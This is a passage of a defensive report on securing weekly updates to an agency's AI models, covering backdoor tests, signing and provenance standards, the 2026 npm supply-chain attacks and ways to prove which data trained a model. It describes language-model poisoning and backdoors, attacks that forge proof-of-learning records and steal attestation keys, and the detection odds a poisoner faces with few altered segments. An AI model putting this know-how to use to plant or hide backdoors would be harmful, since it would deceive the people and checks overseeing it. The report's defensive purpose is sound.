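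A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. Two tests with the same error rates and unrelated errors would both flag an average of only about 0.4 clean updates out of 999, and an update that failed both would be bad about two times in three. In practice, a week of unusual but genuine news could set off two tests at once, especially if both compare the new version with the old one. Microsoft's scanner would complement a version comparison better than a second version comparison would, because it looks for memorised text.

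### What a clean result justifies

In the table, a model that passes the test is about ten times less likely to have a backdoor than it was before the test. That figure depends on the test catching 90% of backdoors, and a detection rate measured on other people's backdoors may not hold for an adversary who has studied the test. Petrowitsch and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that some backdoors can be undetectable in principle.

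An agency can at least measure how often its testers catch the kinds of attack it can think of. Staff could plant harmless backdoors in 20 copies of the model, mix them with clean copies and hand them to testers who don't know which are which. If the testers found all 20, the agency could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 86% of backdoors of that kind. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, the testers would have to check about 150 clean updates without raising an alarm. Producing that many updates is affordable for a small vehicle detector but very expensive for a large language model.

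Passing the same test every week adds limited reassurance, because a test that can't detect a one-character change in a web address will miss it in week 25 as well as in week 1. As with a base model, a pass also covers only the file that the agency tested, so each new version needs its own test.

The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, and the other detection studies mostly used smaller ones. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a much larger model has no hidden behaviour, even if the test runs on it without difficulty.

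Given those limits, a clean result is a reasonable basis for releasing an update to do the same tasks as the version it replaces, with the same tools and network access. It isn't a good reason to relax the screening of new data, or to let the model select targets without the human review that the previous version needed.

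## Signing data and models and recording their origin

A clean test result covers only the exact file tested, so an agency needs signatures to confirm that its machines load that file. It also needs provenance records that show which data went into the file, because someone may discover a poisoned report in that data months after the release. The hypothetical agency that collects 40,000 records a week can use nearly the same procedure for a batch of records and for a finished model.

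### Following a batch and a model through signing

1. The agency hashes each file. A standard function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. The batch has 40,000 hashes, which take up about 1.3 megabytes. The model has far fewer, one each for the parameter files, the settings and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens).

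3. An authorised person or machine signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature.

4. The signer enters the signature in a log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

5. The recipient verifies the files just before using them.

In symbols, for files 1 to n:

h_i = H(file_i)

M = (name_1, h_1), …, (name_n, h_n)

s = Sign(private key, M)

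The recipient should accept the files only if s is a valid signature on the manifest M by a permitted signer and every file on disk has the hash listed in M. The recipient should also reject the files if they include one that M doesn't list.

A single signature over the whole manifest shows that a model's parts belong together. If the agency signed each file separately, someone could combine this week's parameters with last month's tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a single manifest for this kind of reason. It also suggests hashing large files in portions so several processors can share the work.

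If the agency signs a model only at release, a dishonest employee could alter it after training, and the altered file would get a valid signature. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication. The training server could sign when training ends, and the release office could sign after testing. Anyone could then compare the two manifests.

Sigstore, an open-source signing project, reduces the risk of stolen keys by issuing certificates that last only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job proves its identity, receives a certificate, and stores the certificate and signature in a public log. An insider who releases a model in the organisation's name leaves an entry in the log, but someone has to check the log to notice it. The documentation for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing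 1.1.1* (2025), tells signers to monitor the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

A checksum, which is a hash published next to a download, can reveal a damaged file, but it is no substitute for a signature because an attacker who replaces the model can often replace the checksum too. Tanveer notes that a checksum's value as evidence of origin depends on how the recipient authenticated it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software compares checksums automatically, but customers have to verify the signature themselves.

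### Signing the file that people actually run

A valid signature offers limited protection if it doesn't cover every file that affects a model's behaviour. A language model usually comes with a template, which puts the user's message into the format the model expects. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and similar files, which are often unsigned because people edit them after the supplier has signed the parameters. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent this attack, but the paper notes that people rarely do so on open model hubs.

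To run a large model on modest hardware, people often compress it by quantising it, which means storing each parameter less precisely, for instance in about 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed file has a different hash, so the original developer's signature doesn't cover it. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression and compare the hashes.

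A score of zero was partly unavoidable because the file format has no field for the software environment used for compression. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate files from four of the repositories. The published information alone reproduced none of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of the eight target files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor, and five of eight matched on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06%.

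An agency can avoid most of this trouble by compressing the model in-house, signing the result and recording which original it came from. It should run its backdoor tests on the compressed version, since that is the file it will deploy. If it downloads a model that a stranger compressed, the signature shows who published the file but not whether they added a backdoor during compression.

### How the standards fit together

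No single standard covers the whole pipeline, and some of them overlap.

| Standard | What it records | Where the agency would use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | Every file in a bundle, by hash, and who signed the list | Batches of records, base models, releases |
| Sigstore | Who obtained a certificate and what they signed | Certificates and the log |
| in-toto | Any claim about files, with the files' hashes | A common format for the other records |
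| SLSA | Which system built a file, and from what | Training and compression jobs |
| C2PA | The origin of an image or video and its later edits | Drone footage |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The components of a system | An inventory of each release |
| Data & Trust Alliance fields | A dataset's origin, history and permitted uses | Deliveries from allies and contractors |

The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced in June 2025, is the most direct fit for models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a single, separate signature file that can cover a model's parameters, configuration, tokenizer and datasets. The signer can use an organisation's existing certificates, a plain key or Sigstore.

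An OMS signature has three nested layers, as *Sentry* (2025) also describes. The innermost layer is an in-toto statement that lists the files and their hashes. An envelope around the statement holds the signature, and an outer bundle adds the certificate or public key needed to check it. Version 1.0 of in-toto's *Statement layer specification* allows such statements to hold other claims, such as a description of a training job or a test score. If a released model turns out to be biased, auditors can follow these claims back towards the data.

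SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a claim about a build should contain and how far to trust it. Build Level 2 requires a hosted service that authenticates its record of each build (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 also requires isolating builds so that they can't interfere with one another or reach the signing key. Version 1.2 has a separate track for source code, which records whether a change went through review. An agency could treat a training job as a build and record the training code, the base model's hash and the manifests of all the data.

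C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, attaches a signed record to an image or video. The camera can create the record, and editing software can add each later change. This suits drone footage, because software will probably crop and compress it before annotators see it. A hash alone stops matching after the first change, but a C2PA record can list the crop as an edit and refer back to the original. An enemy who captures the drone may also get the working key that its camera signs with, so the agency has to reject anything that drone signs after it goes missing.

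SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for inventories, often called bills of materials. SPDX is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, although its sections for AI models and datasets came later, with SPDX 3.0. CycloneDX has an equivalent for machine learning. In a draft that is one person's proposal and not an internet standard, Sharif objects that both formats document a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. An agency can largely fix this by signing the inventory, for example with Sigstore's Cosign tool, which supports both formats, but a signed inventory may still be incomplete.

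The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has drawn up a shorter list of fields for datasets, covering where the data came from, how and when someone collected it, and what the recipient may do with it. An agency could require fields like these before accepting an ally's or contractor's data, even if the supplier has no signing system.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI, and OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models when people upload them to Google's Kaggle. Sigstore's attestations are more established for ordinary software, and Sigstore lists package services including Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central as adopters. The signing tool for models is less mature, and its developers label version 1.1.1, from October 2025, as alpha software.

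Records of origin are much rarer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. Of these, 29.6% had a record of their base model and only 7.1% had a record of any training dataset. Many of the models without these records are probably experiments that no agency would use, but an agency that downloads a base model should still expect to leave much of its inventory blank.

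### Closed networks and secret sources

An agency can't send signatures from a classified network to a public log, and doing so would reveal how often it updates its models. Sigstore's tool can instead use a private installation with its own log, or a key held in a hardware device. Machines in the field can check signatures offline if they already have the necessary keys and certificates.

A private log gives weaker protection because the people who run it may also run the training servers. One remedy is to have another organisation keep a daily copy of a single hash that summarises the whole log. The log computes this by hashing its entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results, and so on until one hash is left:

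parent = H(left ‖ right)

Here ‖ means joining two pieces of data. The final hash doesn't reveal the entries, but if administrators later rewrite one, the log will no longer match the copies. The same structure lets the agency prove that a batch contains a particular record without showing the others. The proof needs about log₂ n hashes for n records, so 16 are enough for 40,000.

Provenance conflicts with secrecy when a record comes from an informant. The agency can replace the informant's name with a code and keep the key to the codes on a more restricted system. Hashes need some care too. If a record is just a name and a village, an outsider who sees its hash can hash every plausible combination and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record prevents this, provided the number stays secret:

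h = H(random number ‖ record)

SLSA describes signed summaries, in which a trusted verifier examines the full evidence and signs a short statement that the evidence met a certain policy. A cleared office could do this for each batch of data, so that the people who train the model see only the result. They would then depend on that office's competence and honesty. The office would also have to keep the underlying records, because a statement that the batch passed doesn't contain enough information to trace one informant's reports.

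The agency can sign each day's batch of data once and never alter it, then define a training set as a signed list of batch hashes, so it doesn't have to sign older data again when new data arrives. After 25 weeks the list would have 175 hashes, or 5.6 kilobytes. To remove a record, staff can sign an exclusion that refers to the old batch, which preserves the history. However, the daily signing will almost certainly be automatic, and anyone who takes control of the signing machine can sign as the agency.

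Allies will usually sign with their own keys under their own rules. In CoSAI's approach, the recipient decides which identities to trust. The hypothetical agency could accept its ally's key for the ally's 2,000 weekly records and reject it on anything else. The agency could also sign a receipt with the time of arrival, so nobody can backdate a record. Some partners will sign files without recording where the contents came from. Marking those records as untraced is better than filling in a likely source, because a later investigation might take the guess as fact.

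### Signatures that have to outlast quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private keys behind most of today's signatures. Someone could eventually use it to forge a manifest in the agency's name and give it an old date. An agency that may need to prove in 2040 what it trained on in 2026 should therefore sign its old manifests again with a quantum-resistant method before the original signatures become forgeable. Some adversaries collect encrypted messages now to decrypt later, but they can't gain much by collecting signatures, because a signature contains no secret to read.

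The US also has deadlines for national security systems. Sigstore (2025) quotes a policy that requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new products for these systems from 1 January 2027, and for all protocol use by the end of 2031. On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of these systems to move faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). AI developers had privately told the agency about discoveries that affect current cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*), but officials saw no immediate threat.

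The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). This matters for drones and cameras whose signing method is fixed in hardware, so buyers should ask whether the manufacturer can replace both the key and the algorithm after delivery.

The replacement signatures are much larger. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) gives 70 to 72 bytes for a common current method and 4,627 bytes for ML-DSA-87, a strong version of the main American standard. If the hypothetical agency signed all 40,000 records separately, the total size of the signatures would grow from about 2.9 to 185 megabytes a week. A server could handle that easily, but the extra data might be a problem for a drone that sends many small files over a weak radio link. Signing one manifest for each batch avoids most of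 the increase.

Conner compares three ways to protect Sigstore against quantum computers. Adding quantum-resistant signatures to the log is the simplest, but an attacker with a quantum computer could still forge certificates, and recipients could detect the forgery only if they had access to the log. Putting both old and quantum-resistant signatures in each certificate works offline and with existing software, but makes certificates about ten times as large. Signing certificates in batches is more efficient, but every recipient needs new software. When Conner presented the options in May 2026, the project had not chosen one or set a timeline.

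All three protect Sigstore's own records. The signature on the model is quantum-resistant only if the signer also uses a quantum-resistant key, and version 1.1.1 of the model-signing tool accepts only older types of key from hardware devices. An agency that wants to keep its keys in hardware and meet the American rules would need a different tool or a modified version of this one.

The new algorithms could also turn out to have weaknesses, so it is sensible to keep each one replaceable in the pipeline. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) reports changes that let operators restrict which algorithms Sigstore's services accept and let users choose among them. Signature formats are also starting to support the new algorithms. Musings on Digital Identity (2026) describes a new internet specification for using ML-DSA in COSE, the format in which C2PA stores its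 signatures.

### A faithful picture of a decoy

A signature, like a hash, can't show that the enemy staged a scene. If a drone films an inflatable launcher, the camera's signature on the footage is valid, but the model still learns from a decoy. A second signature from the annotator doesn't help if the decoy fooled the annotator too.

CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It says recipients can respond to false claims by no longer trusting whoever signed them. This gives commercial suppliers, which have reputations to lose, a reason to be careful. But it doesn't deter the army that set up the inflatable launcher, because that army never signed anything.

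A valid signature shows only that someone used the named signer's key or account, not that the signer approved the file. In 2026, attackers exploited this difference on a large scale.

### The Miasma worm

On 1 June 2026, attackers published malicious versions of Red Hat's software packages on npm, a public registry for JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) analysed the malware, called Miasma, and counted more than 90 malicious versions across 32 packages. Installing one ran a program that stole passwords and access tokens, then tried to publish infected versions of other packages the victim controlled. Microsoft reported that the malicious Red Hat packages had "authentic provenance signatures".

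According to Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026), the attackers had used a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code to take over an account on GitHub, the site where Red Hat kept the code. The account couldn't change the main version of the code directly, because Red Hat required a review first.

BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the attackers got around the review. npm let Red Hat's automated release job publish packages without a stored password. It checked that each request came from the right repository and a workflow file with the right name, but apparently didn't check the branch (a parallel copy of the code). BoostSecurity inferred this from what npm accepted, without seeing the settings. The attackers created temporary branches, put a fake release file with the expected name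 in each, and ran it.

The build system then produced a signed, accurate record of what had happened. For one package, the record named a branch that had existed for about a second. Anyone who read that field would have been suspicious, but the usual check only confirmed that the package had a valid record from Red Hat's repository. The worm also generated provenance records for packages it later infected on its own, and Microsoft describes those records as forged.

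A rule that accepted only the protected main branch would have stopped the Red Hat packages, but not a related attack three weeks earlier on TanStack, another collection of JavaScript packages. According to SLSA, the attackers planted code in a cache that TanStack's genuine release job later loaded. The code took the job's identity token from memory and published 84 malicious package files. Their signed records correctly listed the expected repository, workflow and branch.

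SLSA argues that the isolation required at Build Level 3 would have prevented the TanStack attack, whereas npm's provenance only reaches Level 2. SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the argument is convincing here because Level 3 specifically forbids one job from contaminating another's cache. The attack also left evidence outside the signed records, since both jobs that published malicious packages failed. An alert for anything published by a failed job could have exposed the attack within minutes.

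An update pipeline has the same weakness if the training job signs its own output, because anyone who can change the training code can produce a malicious model with a valid signature. The agency should keep the signing key in a separate service that the training job can't reach. That service should check the branch, code version and data manifests before it signs. A person should also approve each release. npm has an optional feature that holds a package until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, and BoostSecurity believes it would have stopped the Red Hat attack. Few agencies release models often enough for this extra approval to be a burden.

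### Narrowing the search and recalling data

The provenance records didn't prevent the Red Hat attack, but they helped with the investigation. After npm deleted the malicious versions, Sigstore's log still linked them to specific branches and code changes. BoostSecurity could publish exact version numbers for other organisations to look for on their systems. Red Hat searched its build and dependency records, found no compromised version in any product, and closed the incident on 17 June.

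An agency could recall data in a similar way. Suppose the hypothetical agency learns after 25 weeks, when it holds a million records, that one of its ten annotators has been deliberately mislabelling reports. If annotators signed their labels, staff can pick out that person's 10,000 items and review them in 500 hours, at three minutes each. Without signatures or any other record of who labelled what, the agency might have to recheck all 100,000 contractor-labelled items, which would take 5,000 hours. The training manifests would also show which releases used the bad labels.

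The name on a signature is only a starting point for finding the culprit. GitHub attributed the malicious changes to a legitimate maintainer whose account the attackers were using. If an agency dismissed an annotator solely because bad labels carried their signature, it might punish the victim of a stolen password and leave the attacker with access.

Recalling one source can also miss copies of the same falsehood, such as the border-crossing story that reached all four of the agency's sources. Each copy could be genuinely signed by a different honest person, so removing the original posts would leave the other copies in the training set unless the agency had also recorded where the claim began.

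When an agency gets a model from an outside supplier, it depends on what the supplier chose to record. The supplier can sign a list of training data that leaves out a poisoned dataset, and the signature will still be valid. Showing that the training run used exactly the listed data takes a different kind of proof.

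## Proving which data trained a model

A dishonest supplier can take the agency's signed batch of 40,000 records, add 90 poisoned examples, train on all of them and sign the resulting model as if it had learned from the batch alone. If θ_w is the model in week w and D_w is that week's data, the supplier claims that

θ_w = Train(θ_(w−1), D_w, settings, random seed)

The agency can hash and sign everything in this equation, but it also needs evidence that the equation is true.

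Examining a finished model rarely proves which data trained it. Some methods test whether a model learned from a particular dataset, but *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) acknowledges that the evidence weakens when the dataset is a small part of a larger mix, as a few dozen poisoned records would be. The alternatives are to repeat the training, spot-check a record of it, run it on protected hardware, or require a cryptographic proof.

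### Repeating the training

The most direct check is to train the model again from the declared inputs and compare the hashes of the two models. If the hashes match and the second run used only those inputs, the first run almost certainly used no hidden examples. But ordinary training often produces a slightly different model each time, so the hashes can differ even when nobody has cheated.

The differences come from rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because the format can't store −99,999,999 and rounds it to −100,000,000. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of small units, and the order in which it combines their results can depend on the chip, the number of chips and the timing. *DASH* (2026) reports that repeating the same gradient calculation gave results that differed by around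 0.0001. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on one type of NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. These differences build up over thousands of training steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), repeating the training gave identical results on the same type of GPU but "fundamentally different models" on different types.

Engineers make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of random numbers. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Training this way took 13% to 50% longer for a model with 7 billion parameters, with the largest slowdown for long inputs. The slowdown may shrink, since large developers also want repeatable training for debugging. *DeepSeek-V4*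 (2026) describes routines for repeatable training with "minimal performance overhead".

The replay in *ReplayAudit* needs matching chips and software. An auditor with different hardware needs stricter methods, which can be much slower. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.6-billion-parameter language model trained so that anyone can repeat any step on an NVIDIA or Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs and cost about five times as much as ordinary training. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports identical results from AMD and NVIDIA chips over 200 steps of training an 8-billion-parameter model. Its method checks whether a fast sum was already exact and recalculates it only if it may not have been. This added 12% to 61% to the time per step in the larger tests, but the method works only with a particular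 4-bit number format.

The hypothetical agency would probably have time to repeat its whole weekly update. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2,048 examples in 115 seconds. At that rate, 40,000 records would take about 37 minutes, or just under an hour if making the training repeatable added 50% to the time. The agency's records may be longer and its hardware slower, but even if the run took ten times as long, it would finish well before the next update.

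A different office should do the second run, on its own machine and with a reviewed copy of the training code. If one administrator controls both machines, or both use the same altered code, the hashes will match even if the model contains a backdoor.

### Training records and their forgers

Repeating everything is harder when the training took months or a contractor owns the only suitable hardware. A checker can then repeat selected parts. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer regularly saves the model's parameters and records which examples it used in between. A checker starts from one saved version, W_t, repeats the next k steps and compares its result, W′, with the trainer's:

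distance(W′_(t+k), W_(t+k)) < δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences. Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to help developers show that they had done the work of training a model, so a forgery only had to cost more than honest training. This standard is weak against an intelligence service, which might pay ten times the cost of training to plant a backdoor in a targeting system.

Forging a proof of training turned out to take less computation than training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reviews an attack by Zhang and colleagues that invents a series of saved versions leading to the finished model. The versions are so close together that each gap falls within the checker's tolerance, and the attacker adjusts the fake training examples so that they barely change the parameters. Fang and colleagues found that this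 worked only when the checker used loose settings, such as allowing the model to differ by 10% after 100 steps. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings.

They also found a flaw in the original scheme, which saved effort by checking only the largest changes between saved versions of the model, on the theory that forgeries would contain unusually large jumps. An attacker who knows this can make harmless steps large, so that the checker examines those instead of the forged ones. Checking segments at random avoids this problem, and repeating the training exactly removes the tolerance that the forgers exploited.

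Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, set a harder goal, which they call proof-of-training-data. The record has to identify the data that the trainer really used, even if a forger can spend more than the original training cost. One of their tools derives the order of the examples from the data itself. For examples d_1 to d_n, a hash function H and a random number r, the seed that determines the order is

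s = H(H(d_1) ‖ H(d_2) ‖ … ‖ H(d_n) ‖ r)

If a forger later swaps one record for another, the seed changes and the new order no longer fits the saved versions. The method also works when the trainer receives a series of datasets and trains on each before seeing the next, as in many update pipelines. Each dataset only has to be large enough that nobody can try every possible order.

Their other tool relies on the fact that a model temporarily does better on examples it has just seen. For an example d and saved parameters W, they measure

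M(d, W) = average error on held-out examples − error on d

M should jump in the first version saved after the model trained on d. If the trainer made up that version, the jump is missing. Running the new tests on 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. In experiments on GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, the tests detected made-up versions and data the trainer had skipped.

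But a checker can't measure M for an example that the trainer never listed. Repeating the segment that included the extra example would reveal it, but only if the checker happened to choose that segment. An agency most needs to find backdoors added through small amounts of data, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect them.

### How many segments to check

Suppose a training run has N segments, an attacker altered k of them, and a checker repeats s at random. The chance of finding at least one altered segment is

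P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ 1 − (1 − s/N)^k

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10,000 segments, 20 of them altered, and 500 checks, P is about 64%. Reaching 95% would take about 1,390 checks.

| Altered segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 500 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

The second row is the worrying one because four batches of entirely poisoned data were enough to plant a backdoor in Pythia in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If each segment is one batch, an attacker who did the same would escape detection about four times in five.

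Weekly updates give the checker more chances to catch an attacker. One who alters four segments every week has an 87% chance of being caught within ten weeks, although the backdoor may have been in use for most of that time. An attacker who needs only one successful week is less likely to be caught.

The trainer must hand over hashes of the whole record before anyone chooses which segments to check, because otherwise it could behave honestly only where it expects a check. *ReplayAudit* follows this order. In one test, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update in a run of 100 steps, then let a separate program pick ten steps at random. The program rejected the run at step 35, where the recorded size of the parameter change was zero but the replay produced about 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the check took 145, so spot checks on a short run don't always save much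 time.

Checking the training steps that look suspicious can shorten an audit. When the planted fault was a learning rate four times too high, the faulty steps often stood out in the trainer's reported numbers, and targeted checks cut the auditing time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the fault was skipped updates that didn't stand out, the same strategy took 38% longer than random checks. The researchers used their knowledge of the planted faults to decide how many checks to run, so a real auditor shouldn't count on the same reductions.

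### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program and its data, even from the machine's administrators. The chip can also sign a statement of what it is running, called an attestation. For the attestation to cover training data, the process has to go roughly as follows.

1. When the protected environment starts, the chip records a hash of the software it loads.
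2. The training program hashes the base model, the settings and every data file before using them.
3. It trains the model and hashes the result.
4. It adds these hashes to a report, which the chip signs with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.

An attestation can easily leave out the second step. The GPU check that *EnclaveX* (2026) describes confirms that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper GPU in protected mode, but it provides no information about the data. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting to the properties of large models, explains that reports from Intel's protected virtual machines can include values that the software adds while it runs. A training program could add the hash of its dataset to the report this way.

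Protection now extends to the hardware that large models need. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer system encrypts the links between GPUs as well as the link between GPU and main processor. But an agency may not have such chips, and protected environments on ordinary processors are too slow for whole training runs. When Jin, Zhang and colleagues trained a small image model entirely inside one, training took 31 times as long as usual.

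AFTUNE trains models on ordinary GPUs and uses a protected processor only to repeat selected blocks of the calculation. It increased training time by 11% to 36% for language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The customer never sees the parameters, which matters when the supplier considers them a trade secret. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for older GPUs.

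AFTUNE's detection rates depend heavily on which blocks the customer checks. If a supplier replaced 10% of the training data, checking 20% of all blocks would catch it 36% of the time, while checking 10% of the input blocks, where data enters the model, would catch it 98% of the time. Checking 10% of the input blocks would also catch an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples about 90% of the time. But 90 poisoned examples could fit into two blocks, and by the same formula, that check would find them only about 19% of the time.

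The chip may also be vulnerable. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000 to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations and could then forge attestations for unprotected software. This also threatens GPU attestations, because trust in a typical setup depends on the main processor, as *C8s* (2026) explains. Two other attacks used similar devices on servers with an older type of memory: WireTap, published slightly earlier by largely the same researchers, and Battering RAM, from a separate group.

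All three attacks require physical access to a server. An agency that owns the machines can reduce that risk with locked rooms and inspections, but it has little control over a contractor's data centre. The staff who maintain the servers are best placed to insert such a device, and attestation is partly meant to protect against them.

### Cryptographic proof

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. The trainer first publishes commitments, which are short fingerprints of the data and parameters that would expose any later change to them. It then expresses the training step as equations between whole numbers and answers random challenges about them. A false answer has a negligible chance of passing every challenge. An ally could use such a proof to show that it trained a model on an agreed dataset without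 showing anyone its informants' reports.

Proving which data trained a model still takes far too long for most updates. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved individual LoRA fine-tuning steps for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Each step used a single example and took 122 to 249 seconds to prove on one GPU, plus 156 to 554 seconds to make the cryptographic commitments. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) estimates that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

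At 122 seconds an example, proving one training pass through the agency's 40,000 weekly records would take 56 days on a single GPU, even with the smallest model and without counting the commitments. Several GPUs could share the work, but the agency would need at least eight running all week to prove training that one machine might finish in an hour. Memory is another limit. In Xia and colleagues' measurements, one step for a model with 13 billion parameters and long inputs needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has, and took 327 seconds on an 80-gigabyte one.

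Buyers should also check what a "proof of training" proves. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs much less computation. Its main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, however long the training had been. But the method proves how well the finished model scores on examples the auditor picks, not which data trained it, so a model with a hidden backdoor could score very well and still get a valid proof.

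### Choosing a method

| Method | Added cost | Scale reached | What the agency has to trust | Fit for weekly updates on a closed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repetition, matching hardware | A second run, with both runs 13–50% slower | Exact replay at 14 billion parameters | The office that does the second run, the shared code | Good for fine-tuning |
| Full repetition, different hardware | From 12% to about five times, plus the second run | 1.6 billion parameters for a full run, 8 billion for 200 steps | The software that makes results match | Possible, but rarely necessary |
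| Records and spot checks | 1.3% for Choi and colleagues' new tests, plus any replay | Mostly small language models, up to 14 billion parameters with exact replay | Random selection, a checker who may see the data | Fair, but likely to miss small additions |
| Protected hardware | 11–36% for AFTUNE | 14 billion parameters | The chip maker, everyone with physical access | Good as an extra layer |
| Cryptographic proof | About 1,000 times the training step | Single LoRA steps at 13 billion parameters | The mathematics and the proof software | Poor at present |

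For an agency that does its own fine-tuning, a full second run seems the best choice. It detects a single extra example as reliably as a thousand and needs no outside connection. If a contractor does the training, the agency could require sealed records and exact replay, and use protected hardware if the contractor won't reveal its parameters. On a closed network, staff would also have to bring in the chip maker's certificates and lists of revoked keys.

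Some systems already combine these methods. AFTUNE uses sealed records, spot checks and protected hardware, and can check both a model's fine-tuning and its later answers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs tied to the origin of the data and the rules for using it. In ZkAudit, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it, a developer commits to its data and model, and proves that training on that data produced the model. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden data, such as whether it contains a certain kind of record.

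An agency could build a simpler record of its model's training history from the signed manifests it already keeps. Each week's entry would contain the hashes of the previous model, the new data, the training code and the new model, along with the results of the second run and the backdoor tests. The record must include every week, because each update starts from the previous week's model. If nobody verified week 12, the proof for week 13 shows only that the agency correctly updated a model of uncertain origin.

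The record usually starts with a downloaded base model whose training nobody outside the supplier can repeat. OPEN-1B is a rare exception, but it performs worse than a comparable open model trained on ten times as much text.

### A correct proof of training on bad data

Even a perfect proof only shows that the listed data produced the model. If the list includes footage of an inflatable launcher labeled "launcher", an honest second training run will reproduce the same mistake bit for bit. *ReplayAudit* explicitly does not cover poison that was already in the agreed dataset. Donaghy and colleagues correctly argue that full auditing makes it possible to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. But if an attacker got 250 documents into a public web archive before the developer copied it, those documents would be part of the disclosed data, and every step of the audit would pass.

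The same applies to the code and the choice of records. If a filter drops every report from one unit, a proof can confirm that the filter ran as written, but someone still has to read the filter and decide whether it should be there.

A proof makes the other defences more useful, because an attacker then has to put the poison in the listed data, where screening might find it. If screening fails and staff later have to recall bad records, they can also be confident that their list of affected versions is complete.

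## Releasing updates and undoing bad ones

A new version that has passed its tests hasn't yet handled the agency's current work. The agency can limit the damage from any faults the tests missed by releasing the new version in stages and keeping the old one ready to switch back to.

### From frozen data to full release

1. Freeze the dataset. Staff sign the list of batches and accept no late additions, which would skip some of the screening.

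2. Train the candidate version from that list, and repeat the run in a second office if possible.

3. Compare the candidate with the last version the agency trusts, which may be older than the one in service.

4. Run the two versions side by side. Both rank the same incoming reports, but analysts see only the old version's rankings and nobody acts on the new ones.

5. Give the candidate to a few users.

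6. Widen the release in stages, for example to a quarter of users and then to everyone, with a pause at each stage to look for problems.

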